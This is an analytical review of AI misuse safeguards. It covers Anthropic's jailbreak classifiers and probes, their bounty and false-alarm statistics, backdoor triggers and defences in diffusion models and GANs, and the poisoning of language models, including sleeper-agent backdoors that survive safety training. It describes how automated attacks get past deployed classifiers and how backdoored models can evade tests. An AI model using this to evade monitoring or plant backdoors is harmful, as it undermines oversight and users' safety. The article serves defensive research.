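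The weights are necessary because an ordinary loss would train the probe to raise its score for harmless text that is sometimes followed by something dangerous. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only the first becomes dangerous. The probe's target for that paragraph would be 1 in the first exchange and 0 in the second, so its best output would be 50%.

If a probe scores the opening at −4 and the dangerous part at 3, their weights are about 0.1% and 99.9%, treating each as a single position, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the same two scores came from a harmless exchange, nearly all the weight would fall on the 3, a confident false alarm, and the penalty would be heavy. This asymmetry suits a system in which a single high score stops the whole answer.

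Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 saved exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and combining them lowered it most. With activations from all layers, the rate was about 1.4%, nearly as good as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But nobody had designed those attacks against the probe, and it flagged harmless science questions more often than the separate classifier did.

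### Combining the scores

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system adds its score to that of the second-stage classifier:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined score is −0.7. With a threshold of zero (the real one isn't public), the answer would continue. If the classifier's score were 1 instead, the combined score would be 1.55 and the answer would stop.

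Averaging helps because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. On the saved attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with one classifier also worked better than pairing two classifiers, and it used less compute. The exact weights matter little, since equal weights did almost as well.

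Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also claims that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activations than over its output. This claim is plausible, but testing on saved attacks can't establish it.

### Results of the four systems

The first column of the table shows the compute used for classification relative to a rebuilt version of the 2025 system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

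| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the best-supported result. If the original classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, 3.5% of that is roughly 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of about 1%.

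The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but the baseline is the 0.38% measured on the original sample of 5,000 conversations. The drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the same design, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. Still, one refusal in 2,000 exchanges is low enough for a commercial service.

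The final vulnerability rate is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, testers would find about 3.7 on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time if the attempts were independent, which they aren't, because people refine the same attack over many tries. At the exchange classifier's rate, the average would be 1.8, so finding one isn't real evidence that the probe made the system safer. The result does suggest that Anthropic saved most of the computation without an obvious loss of protection.

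The case for reading the prompt and response together is stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 finds in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest system's rate. Even this comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds and the systems guarded different Claude models.

Bounty programmes also miss jailbreaks. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that an automated attack got at least 92% of a set of harmful biology prompts past the deployed classifiers of three Claude models, with little loss of capability. A low rate of discovery in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that classifiers can withstand an attacker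 with good tools and plenty of time.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier outputs a score, and the operator decides how high it must be before the system acts. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that false alarms could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. For the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat by itself. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to pass the vast majority of known attacks to the second stage.

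Anthropic has accepted far more false alarms with more dangerous models. For Fable 5, it set the classifiers to trigger on any request that did not look very clearly safe, including requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its general index triggered the safeguards, and another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain more science than everyday traffic, so the rates aren't comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The tests also predate the August update to the biology rules.

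A large margin is easier to tolerate if a false alarm does the user little harm. When Fable 5's classifiers trigger, a less capable Claude model answers most of the flagged requests. A student with a harmless question still gets an answer, though a somewhat weaker one, and an attacker gets a model that is less able to help. Biologists doing professional research lose the most because they need the stronger model. Even after the update, Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for that work.

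### Why most flags are false

Even a very low flag rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Take a million exchanges and a flag rate of 0.05%, which gives 500 flags. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten of the exchanges are attacks and the classifier catches nine. The share of flags that are real is then

$$\frac{\text{share that are attacks}\times\text{share of attacks caught}}{\text{flag rate}}=\frac{0.00001\times0.9}{0.0005}=1.8\%$$

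The other 491 flags fall on harmless exchanges. Catching the tenth attack would only raise the share of correct flags to 2%. For half the flags to be correct, the system would have to catch the same nine attacks with 18 flags, nearly 28 times fewer than it raises now. If attacks were ten times as common, about 15% of the flags would be correct with no change to the classifier.

Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation with real numbers. During a month of monitoring, the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, but Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of those were attacks. Even the operator doesn't know what share of attacks the system catches in real use, because it can't count the ones nobody noticed.

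### Blocking, review and account bans

Blocking a single answer can be justified even when the flag is 98% likely to be false. In the example, the system interrupts 491 harmless exchanges to stop nine attempts to get weapons information, and most operators would accept that. The false alarms aren't spread evenly across users, though. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemist may be blocked often, while most users never are.

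Blocking also shows attackers what the classifier catches. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards concerning the development of advanced language models, but reversed this within weeks. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed" but that hiding them had been the wrong choice.

Human review is limited instead by reviewers' time. Five hundred cases per million exchanges is manageable for a small service but not for one with billions of exchanges, so reviewers need a way to decide what to read first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation and returns the type of harm, a priority score and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed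 the conversation.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false flags, far too many to block or read. The system therefore only marks conversations for later investigation, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes, and relies heavily on the priority score to sort them. The 78% and 94% measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count attacks that both missed. But Zhang and colleagues say the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

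Banning an account on a single flag would be a mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a harmless user who has 1,000 exchanges has about a 39% chance of at least one flag. Waiting for three flags would lower that to about 1.4% if false alarms were independent, but a toxicologist who asks similar questions every day could reach three quickly. Repeated flags are a good reason to review an account, but the decision to ban should depend on what the reviewer finds.

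Reviewing an account's history can also reveal attacks that no single exchange would. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a system for this to business customers. It looks for misuse spread over many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, when the system finds a suspicious pattern, the customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back. The team can often tell whether an employee had a legitimate reason to ask, while Anthropic's reviewers could only guess.

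### Cascades at Google and OpenAI

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold and flags those it scores above the upper one. Requests in between go to a language model, which decides alone. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

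Their main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole text, so 20 harmful tokens scoring 5 and 9,980 harmless ones scoring −1 still average about −0.99. One of their solutions averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, much as Anthropic's system acts on its running average at any point in the answer. Training directly on long prompts would also have helped, but would have required more than ten times the resources. None of their techniques significantly reduced the success of adaptive attacks.

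Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's cascade as a fast filter that checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous topic, such as biology, followed by a more expensive classifier that examines the conversations that are. A topic filter is simpler to build than a detector of jailbreak attempts, but it sends every harmless biology question to the second stage, which could become expensive in a service that many scientists use.

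Monitoring for many kinds of misuse may require many probes at once. *GateWatch* (2026) stress-tests a design that runs 1,000 probes beside one model. Each probe is a logical rule that an engineer can read, which should make false alarms easier to explain. However, the best ordinary probe was more accurate.

### When the classifier isn't running

Some failures are unrelated to the classifier's accuracy. During tests of the 2025 prototype, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged a response, which made one participant seem to have found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs and recommend testing the complete system as well as the classifier.

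A bigger gap came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over an 11-month period. Refusal rates and bounty results can't reveal such a gap because they cover only traffic that passes through the classifier. Operators also need to check regularly that the classifier is switched on for every route to the model.

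## Finding and removing backdoors in diffusion models and GANs

The classifiers in the last two sections screen for harmful requests and answers, but an input that triggers a backdoor can look harmless. An attacker plants the backdoor before the model reaches its operator, for example by altering an open model and sharing the result. The operator, who doesn't know the trigger, then has to find the backdoor and remove it without making the model's ordinary images worse.

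*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared nine backdoor attacks and four defences on diffusion models. The fastest attack on Stable Diffusion took 17 seconds and needed no training data.

### How a trigger steers the denoising

A trigger can be a pattern in the starting noise or a word or phrase in the prompt. To see how a noise trigger works, start with ordinary training, which mixes noise into an image one step at a time:

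$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Together, these steps give the noising formula from the opening section, and the noise at the last step is centred on zero.

Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, describe three well-known noise attacks with one general formula:

$$x^*_t=a_t\,x^*_{t-1}+b_t\,\delta+\sqrt{c_t}\,\epsilon$$

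Here $\delta$ is the trigger and $x^*_0$ is the image the attacker wants. The coefficients differ between attacks, and setting $b_t$ to zero gives back the ordinary formula. Otherwise each step adds a little of the trigger as well as noise. After $t$ steps the result has the form

$$x^*_t=A_t\,x^*_0+B_t\,\delta+\sqrt{C_t}\,\epsilon$$

By the last step $A_t$ is close to zero, so the noise is centred on $B_t\delta$. If $B_t\delta$ is 0.5 at some pixel, the starting values there average 0.5 instead of 0. The network learns to reverse both processes. It turns ordinary noise into ordinary images. When it starts from shifted noise, it removes a little of the trigger and adds a little of the attacker's image at each step.

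A noise trigger is dangerous only if an attacker can influence the starting noise. A service that draws its own noise gives users no direct way to insert one. Prompt triggers are a wider danger because anyone who can type a prompt can use them, and they work with normal starting noise. The attacker links the trigger to the chosen result by altering the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the denoiser.

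Besides backdoors that produce one fixed image, Lin and colleagues list some that paste a patch into the picture, add an object, replace one object with another or change the style. A detector that looks for one kind of result can easily miss the others.

### Checking the starting noise or the finished images

DisDet (2024) checks whether the starting noise has the statistics that random noise should have. It needs access to that noise but not to the model's weights, and like any check of the noise, it can't detect a trigger in the prompt. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 noise values, and their average should be within about 0.018 of zero two-thirds of the time. A trigger that raised a tenth of the values by 0.5 would shift the average by 0.05, which is enough to be suspicious. Checking only the average would miss a trigger whose increases and decreases cancelled out, so a real detector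 has to compare other statistics too.

UFID (2024) changes the input at random and checks how much the resulting images vary. Ordinary inputs give varied images, while a triggered input may keep producing the attacker's image. The method needs only ordinary queries to the model, but it typically generates four images to check one prompt.

Truong and Le object that both methods need a set of candidate triggers, which a defender rarely has. This objection is sound for someone inspecting a model before release, but it matters less for an operator who screens inputs as they arrive, because an attacker has to supply the trigger to activate the backdoor.

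### Sudden changes between denoising steps

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, designed a method for an outside auditor whom the model's owner won't allow to see the weights. The owner instead hands over logs of the noise predictions made while generating images. For a prompt $c$, the auditor calculates

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

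where $\hat\epsilon_t(c)$ is the noise predicted at step $t$ and MSE is the average squared difference. TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. Predictions normally change smoothly from one step to the next, but when a trigger pulls the image toward the attacker's target, they jump.

The auditor needs logs from 500 clean prompts to estimate the score's mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step. The method flags a prompt if its score exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any monitored step. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at the steps where clean prompts' scores vary most to 6 where they vary least. Using a low multiplier at every step would cause too many false alarms. If scores were normally distributed and independent across steps, a multiplier of 2.5 at all 30 monitored steps would flag about 17% of clean prompts.

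The table shows accuracy in percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Half the prompts contained a trigger, so guessing would score 50%. NaviT2I is an earlier method that needs the model's internal activations.

| Backdoor | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | 91.9 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| Patch, one-token trigger | 50.9 | 91.4 | 93.8 |
| Patch, sentence trigger | 58.9 | 74.5 | 91.2 |
| Object replaced by editing the weights | 54.2 | 63.4 | 74.4 |
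| Object replaced by personalised fine-tuning | 66.7 | 52.7 | 74.9 |

UFID works well when the backdoor dictates the whole image. It does little better than guessing when the backdoor controls only a patch, because the rest of the image still varies. NaviT2I relies mainly on the first denoising step, so it misses the personalised backdoor, which acts later. TNC uses more of the denoising process and has the best accuracy in every row of the table.

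The method is still too inaccurate to block prompts automatically. At 74.4% accuracy, its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to about 51 percentage points. If the two rates were equal, it would miss about a quarter of triggered prompts and flag about a quarter of clean ones. On the same assumption, even the 96.2% accuracy would mean flagging nearly 4% of clean prompts. An auditor can tolerate these errors if a person then looks at the images. But the auditor can find a backdoor from the logs only if somebody uses its trigger during the audit.

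Average accuracy was lower on SDXL, at 78.5% over four backdoors. Stable Diffusion 3 works differently, so Wang and colleagues compared successive images instead of noise predictions. They detected the two patch backdoors with 76.7% and 85.4% accuracy, while NaviT2I scored about 51% on both. The tests cover only prompt triggers, so they don't show how well TNC detects triggers in the noise.

Wang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. When they trained a backdoored model to keep its predictions smooth, detection became less accurate, but ordinary and triggered images both became much worse. When they confined a patch backdoor to the late steps that the detector doesn't monitor, the backdoor never worked, because those steps only refine detail. They didn't try this with other kinds of backdoor. Detection accuracy also drops sharply if the clean logs used a different guidance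 setting, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, from the prompt under test. The auditor therefore needs a separate baseline for each setting.

### Reconstructing a trigger that nobody has used yet

Trigger inversion can find a noise backdoor before anyone activates it. The defender freezes the model, adds an adjustable pattern to random noise, and optimises the pattern until the model behaves as a backdoored model would. This normally requires access to the weights, because the optimisation needs gradients.

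The search for a trigger needs a sign of success that doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's target image. Elijah, published in 2024, relies on how a backdoored model removes its trigger during denoising. It looks for a pattern that shifts the model's output at the first step as a trigger would, then generates images with that pattern and checks whether they are suspiciously alike.

TERD, from the same year, estimates the trigger pattern by comparing the denoising results for two different noise inputs that carry the same candidate pattern. It uses this estimate to generate the likely target image, then uses the image to refine the estimate. TERD checks the model for a backdoor by measuring how far the recovered pattern departs from ordinary noise, and can also use the pattern to screen new inputs.

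Lin and colleagues tested TERD's input screening against three noise attacks called BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The screening correctly classified every clean and triggered input. However, the test was fairly easy, with small images and conspicuous triggers, and it left out a fourth attack, InviBackdoor, whose trigger is designed to be hard to see.

Truong and Le found that Elijah and TERD often fail when the trigger has a complicated pattern or when the attacker poisoned only a small part of the training data. Their own method, PureDiffusion, looks for the trigger's effect at many denoising steps instead of only the first. It also requires the pattern to cause similar shifts from different starting noise. They report near-perfect detection, even with triggers on which the other two methods failed, but they made this comparison themselves, as developers of a competing method.

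All three methods reconstruct patterns in noise. A backdoor in the text encoder has no such pattern to recover, so a model can pass these checks and still respond to a trigger in the prompt.

### Using the recovered trigger for repair

Once the defender has a trigger, they can use the model to generate examples of the behaviour to remove. Elijah retrains the model so that adding the recovered trigger no longer shifts its output, while keeping its behaviour on clean noise. Diff-Cleanse, another method from 2024, removes neurons instead.

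The next table gives Elijah's results in Lin and colleagues' tests. MSE here measures the distance between the triggered image and the attacker's target, so a successful repair should raise it. FID is computed on ordinary images, and lower is again better. The figures after repair are the starting scores plus the reported changes.

| Attack | MSE before | MSE after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
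| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 0.36 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 0.16 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 0.11 | 19.7 | 31.4 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.2 | 18.9 |

Elijah worked best against BadDiffusion, with almost no loss of image quality. Against TrojDiff, it moved the output only slightly away from the target and made ordinary images much worse, even though the repair ran for 500 passes through the data, compared with 11 for BadDiffusion.

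The InviBackdoor result is the most worrying. The backdoor was as strong as before, but ordinary images improved enormously, perhaps because the extra training repaired damage from the attack. An operator who judged the repair by image quality would think it had worked very well. Lin and colleagues report distances rather than attack success rates for these attacks, so the share of triggered inputs that still worked is unknown.

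They didn't test Diff-Cleanse. Pruning can work only if the backdoor depends on neurons that the model doesn't need to generate ordinary images. Encouragingly, Lin and colleagues found that some neurons in a model attacked with BadDiffusion responded much more strongly to triggered noise than to clean noise. In a Stable Diffusion model with a prompt trigger, the differences between neurons were smaller at first and grew as denoising went on, so choosing which ones to remove may be harder. Retraining and pruning also both depend on the inversion, because a wrong pattern would make them target the wrong behaviour.

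### Repairing a model with a prompt trigger

Concept erasure is a natural method to try for removing prompt triggers. T2IShield, for example, uses the model's attention maps to find suspicious words, then edits the model to treat them as an empty prompt. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of five object-replacement backdoors to zero, but the accuracy score for ordinary prompts also fell to zero in all five cases, from between 71% and 84%. The result isn't evidence of a successful repair, because either the edit ruined the models or something went wrong in the evaluation.

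Rewording each prompt before it reaches the model is simpler and needs no access to the weights. It barely affected ordinary accuracy, but replacing words with synonyms left four of the backdoors working on 40% to 100% of prompts and raised the success rate of one of them from 40.3% to 83.3%.

Wang and colleagues repair the model without working out which words are the trigger. They begin with one flagged prompt and have a language model write 100 longer versions that contain the original wording unchanged, so the trigger must still be there. A clean reference model and the backdoored model each draw every version. Training then minimises

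$$\big\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t})-\epsilon\big\|^2+\lambda\cos\!\big(\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t}),\,\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{poison},t})\big)$$

where $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{poison},t}$ are noised copies of the two models' pictures, and the model reads the same triggered prompt for both. The first term teaches it to denoise the clean picture correctly. The cosine is high when the two noise predictions point in the same direction, so the second term pushes them apart and disrupts the path to the attacker's image. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found the anomaly, and takes about three minutes on one high-end processor.

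Each cell below gives the remaining attack success rate in percent, followed by the FID on clean prompts in brackets. UCE and REFACT are general editing methods that change the cross-attention layers and the text encoder, respectively.

| Backdoor | Before repair | UCE | REFACT | TNC repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one-token trigger | 100 (39.3) | 0.8 (128.5) | 0.5 (39.4) | 0 (43.5) |
| Patch, sentence trigger | 100 (41.2) | 0.1 (46.7) | 74.5 (41.2) | 0 (46.6) |
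| Object replaced by editing | 46.8 (36.3) | 0.6 (112.4) | 37.3 (36.8) | 4 (44.4) |
| Object replaced by fine-tuning | 92.9 (54.8) | 91.4 (73.3) | 81.7 (54.8) | 2 (35.1) |

Erasing a trigger's meaning works poorly when the attacker has redirected an existing concept. If a phrase containing "dog" now produces zebras, erasing its meaning stops the zebras but doesn't restore the dogs. The TNC repair avoids this problem because its reference pictures show the correct output.

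After repair, the backdoors' average success rate was 1.5%, which is very good, but the average FID is misleading. It improved slightly, from 42.9 to 42.4, only because the model with the personalised backdoor improved so much. The other three models got worse by 4 to 8 points. The comparison also somewhat favours the repair, because FID here measures similarity to images from a clean reference model, and the repair used images from a clean Stable Diffusion 1.4 for training.

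Both parts of the method contributed. The average success rate after repair was 39.2% without the cosine term, and 29.7% when the same amount of training was spread over all denoising steps. On SDXL, the full method reduced the four success rates to between 0% and 5.5% and raised FID by 0.1 to 6.4 points.

The repair still depends on someone finding a triggered prompt, and TNC's detector is weakest on object replacement. The repair also trains against only the backdoor that the prompt activates, so it would not search for a second backdoor with a different trigger.

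### Why sampling a GAN's images can miss a backdoor

A backdoored GAN generator produces the attacker's image for particular random inputs and normal images for the rest, and it has no denoising steps to monitor. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) studies the threat this poses to companies that download a generator because they can't train their own.

The obvious check is to generate many images and look for odd ones. If the inputs that produce the attacker's image have a total probability $p$, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random samples is

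$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If the backdoor's probability $p$ is one in a billion, a million samples have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. Raising the chance to 95% would take about three billion samples, or roughly 35 days at 1,000 images a second. The probability can also be far smaller. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a generator with 128 input numbers whose backdoor appears only when all of them are positive. That happens once in $2^{128}$ samples, so no feasible amount of sampling would find it.

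Their experiments were consistent with the arithmetic. They backdoored small generators to produce an image unlike anything in the training data, then compared a million outputs from each generator with that image. None resembled it. The closest output from a handwritten-digit generator retrained to contain the backdoor was at a squared distance of 1,814 from the planted image, compared with 1,820 for the clean generator. They knew which image to look for, but a real inspector might not recognise the attacker's image even if it appeared.

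### What inspecting the network adds

A defender with access to the weights can use gradients, instead of random sampling, to search for the input whose output is closest to a suspected image. This search clearly revealed the backdoor in the retrained digit generator, getting within a squared distance of 0.002 of the planted image, compared with 821 on the clean generator.

The search failed when the attacker had instead enlarged the network with extra units. It got no closer than 816 on the digit generator, about the same as with no backdoor. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the separate units made the gradients too weak to follow. But the extra units also left large blocks of zeros in the weight matrices, where the old and new parts didn't connect. An inspector can look for such blocks, parallel paths through the network, unusually large bias values, and neurons that stay inactive on ordinary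 inputs.

No single check detected every backdoor. In StyleGAN, a much larger generator that makes realistic faces, the weights of the altered layer looked normal, and searching for the target seemed to be the only way to find the backdoor. To run that search, a defender needs some idea of the target, and in these tests the defender had the exact image.

Rawat and colleagues tested pruning as a way to repair four backdoored digit generators. They ran 10,000 ordinary inputs through each one and switched off the least responsive half of the neurons in one layer. Ordinary digits changed little. In three of the generators, the trigger no longer produced the planted image properly, but it produced a normal digit in only one of them. The fourth still produced the planted image almost unchanged. Rawat and colleagues call this a preliminary exploration, and it covers only small networks.

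Another suggested defence is to train the generator further on ordinary inputs, in the hope that it will forget its response to the trigger. This may not be enough by itself. If the generator is trained only to reproduce its own ordinary images, it can already do so before training starts, so the training would do little to remove the backdoor. Training a new generator to copy the ordinary outputs avoids that problem, because the copy never has to learn the trigger, but it takes more computing power and skill.

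### Repairing a suspect model or replacing it

Replacing a backdoored model is usually better than repairing it if a trusted copy exists. An operator can download the model again from its original publisher and check the file against the published checksum. A match rules out tampering during distribution, but not a backdoor already in the publisher's version. Repair offers less assurance because a low attack success rate applies only to triggers the defender knows about.

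Wang and colleagues prefer repairing a model to replacing it because a service provider may have fine-tuned it on private data, and replacing it would lose what it learned. But a provider who still has that data can fine-tune a clean copy of the base model. The repair method also needs a clean reference model, so an operator who can use it may already have a suitable replacement. However, the reference can be a different, weaker model. The SDXL tests used the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, which few operators would accept as a substitute.

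Replacing a backdoored GAN may mean training a new one. StyleGAN reportedly took more than 41 days to train on a single processor of its time. Many companies could afford that, but they would also need the training images and people who know how to train such a model.

Repair makes most sense when the data or the clean base model is gone, or as a stopgap while a replacement is in training. The operator should still treat the repaired model as suspect by generating the starting noise or GAN inputs with a secure random number generator that users can't influence, and by checking finished images before anyone sees them.

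## Repairing a language model after poisoning or harmful fine-tuning

Restoring a clean copy is also the best way to repair a damaged language model. The owner first has to find out what changed, which may be the pretraining data, a fine-tuning set or the weights. If they have a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the change, they can restore it and repeat the later training on clean data. Otherwise, they have to locate the damage and repair the weights.

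The owner then needs to test whether the bad behaviour returns when the repaired model is trained a little further on ordinary data. The owner also needs to compare the repaired model's scores on ordinary tasks with those from before the repair, to see whether it has lost any ability.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install it, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

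Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples in the training data mattered much more than their percentage. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison.

Finding 250 planted documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens is very hard. Missing 100 of them might leave too few to backdoor a retrained model, but the owner doesn't know how many the attacker planted. If the attacker planted 2,500, a search that caught 90% of them would still leave 250. Further training on clean text is not a dependable alternative. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the output to German weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps.

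### Tracing poisoned examples and reversing their effect

Tracing is more practical for fine-tuning sets because they are much smaller. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, studied models that summarise documents. They simulated an attacker who altered some example summaries to reverse the sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or skew how a demographic group appears. These attacks need no trigger, so the trained model misbehaves on ordinary documents.

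The defence starts by estimating each training example's influence, which is how much the loss on a clean example would change if the training example counted for more:

$$I(i,c)=-\nabla L_c^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L_i$$

$L_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, $L_c$ is the loss on clean example $c$, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Suppose a model has a single weight, the curvature is 2, and the loss gradient is 4 for the training example and −3 for the clean one. The influence is $-(-3)\times\frac12\times4=6$, which is positive, so giving the training example more weight would increase the loss on the clean one.

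Inverting $H$ isn't feasible for a language model, so Thota and Nilizadeh use an approximation. They average the influence over 1,000 clean documents and keep the 20% of training examples with the largest absolute scores. Separate classifiers then check these examples for signs of an attack, such as a gloomy summary of a cheerful article. Choosing which signs to check for requires some idea of what the attacker wanted.

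With 10% of the data poisoned, the top fifth contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and attack. The paper reports 84% to 94% recall after filtering. This presumably counts only the poisoned examples that reached the filter, since it couldn't find the others. If so, the two stages together found about 60% to 80% of the poisoned examples.

Unlearning then reverses ordinary training on the examples found:

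$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is a small batch of suspect examples and $\alpha$ is the step size. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to reduce the loss, so adding it makes the model worse at reproducing the poisoned summaries. The loss has no upper limit, so too many steps would ruin the model. Thota and Nilizadeh allow at most 50 steps, check the model on clean documents every ten steps, and go back to the previous checkpoint if its score falls below 95% of the original.

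This stopped the attack's behaviour on new documents in 85.3% of poisoned cases, averaged over nine models and six datasets. Quality barely changed, as ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.004.

Removing the suspect examples and retraining recovered 100%, which is surprising because the search misses some of the poison. The few poisoned examples left may have had little effect. Retraining took 18 minutes in this comparison and unlearning took 14, so retraining is the better choice for an owner who still has the data. Unlearning makes more sense for larger models, for which Thota and Nilizadeh give a time of about 8 minutes once the influence scores have been computed, compared with several hours for retraining.

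An attacker who knows about the defence can spread the poison over examples with high, medium and low influence, which reduced recall from 90.4% to 73.8%. The effect on recovery is unclear, because the paper's introduction reports 78% to 82% recovery under adaptive attack, while its results section reports 89.2% for this attack and 90.5% for the standard one.

### What Sleeper Agents found

When an attacker has planted a backdoor and the training data are gone, the owner may try to train the misbehaviour away. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models they had backdoored themselves. In one design, a marker in the prompt made the model repeat a hostile sentence. In another, described in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was the current year in the system prompt, so a model could pass every safety test and then misbehave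 after release.

The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that in some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better. This can happen when the search for bad behaviour finds only prompts that resemble the real trigger. Training then penalises misbehaviour on those prompts, and the model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving only on the exact trigger, so testers see fewer failures even though the backdoor still works.

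Later work has narrowed this conclusion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, probably because a search over activations can find the internal change that a trigger causes without finding the trigger itself. The paper also cites simple probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a case of misbehaviour scored higher than an ordinary case more than 99% of the time. However, researchers had planted the backdoors in these experiments, and a real attacker could try to train the model to evade the probe.

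### Finding an unknown trigger

Knowing the trigger makes repair much easier, because the owner can then train the model directly to ignore it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to output fragments of their poisoning data, which gives the scanner a list of candidate triggers. A real trigger also draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact wording.

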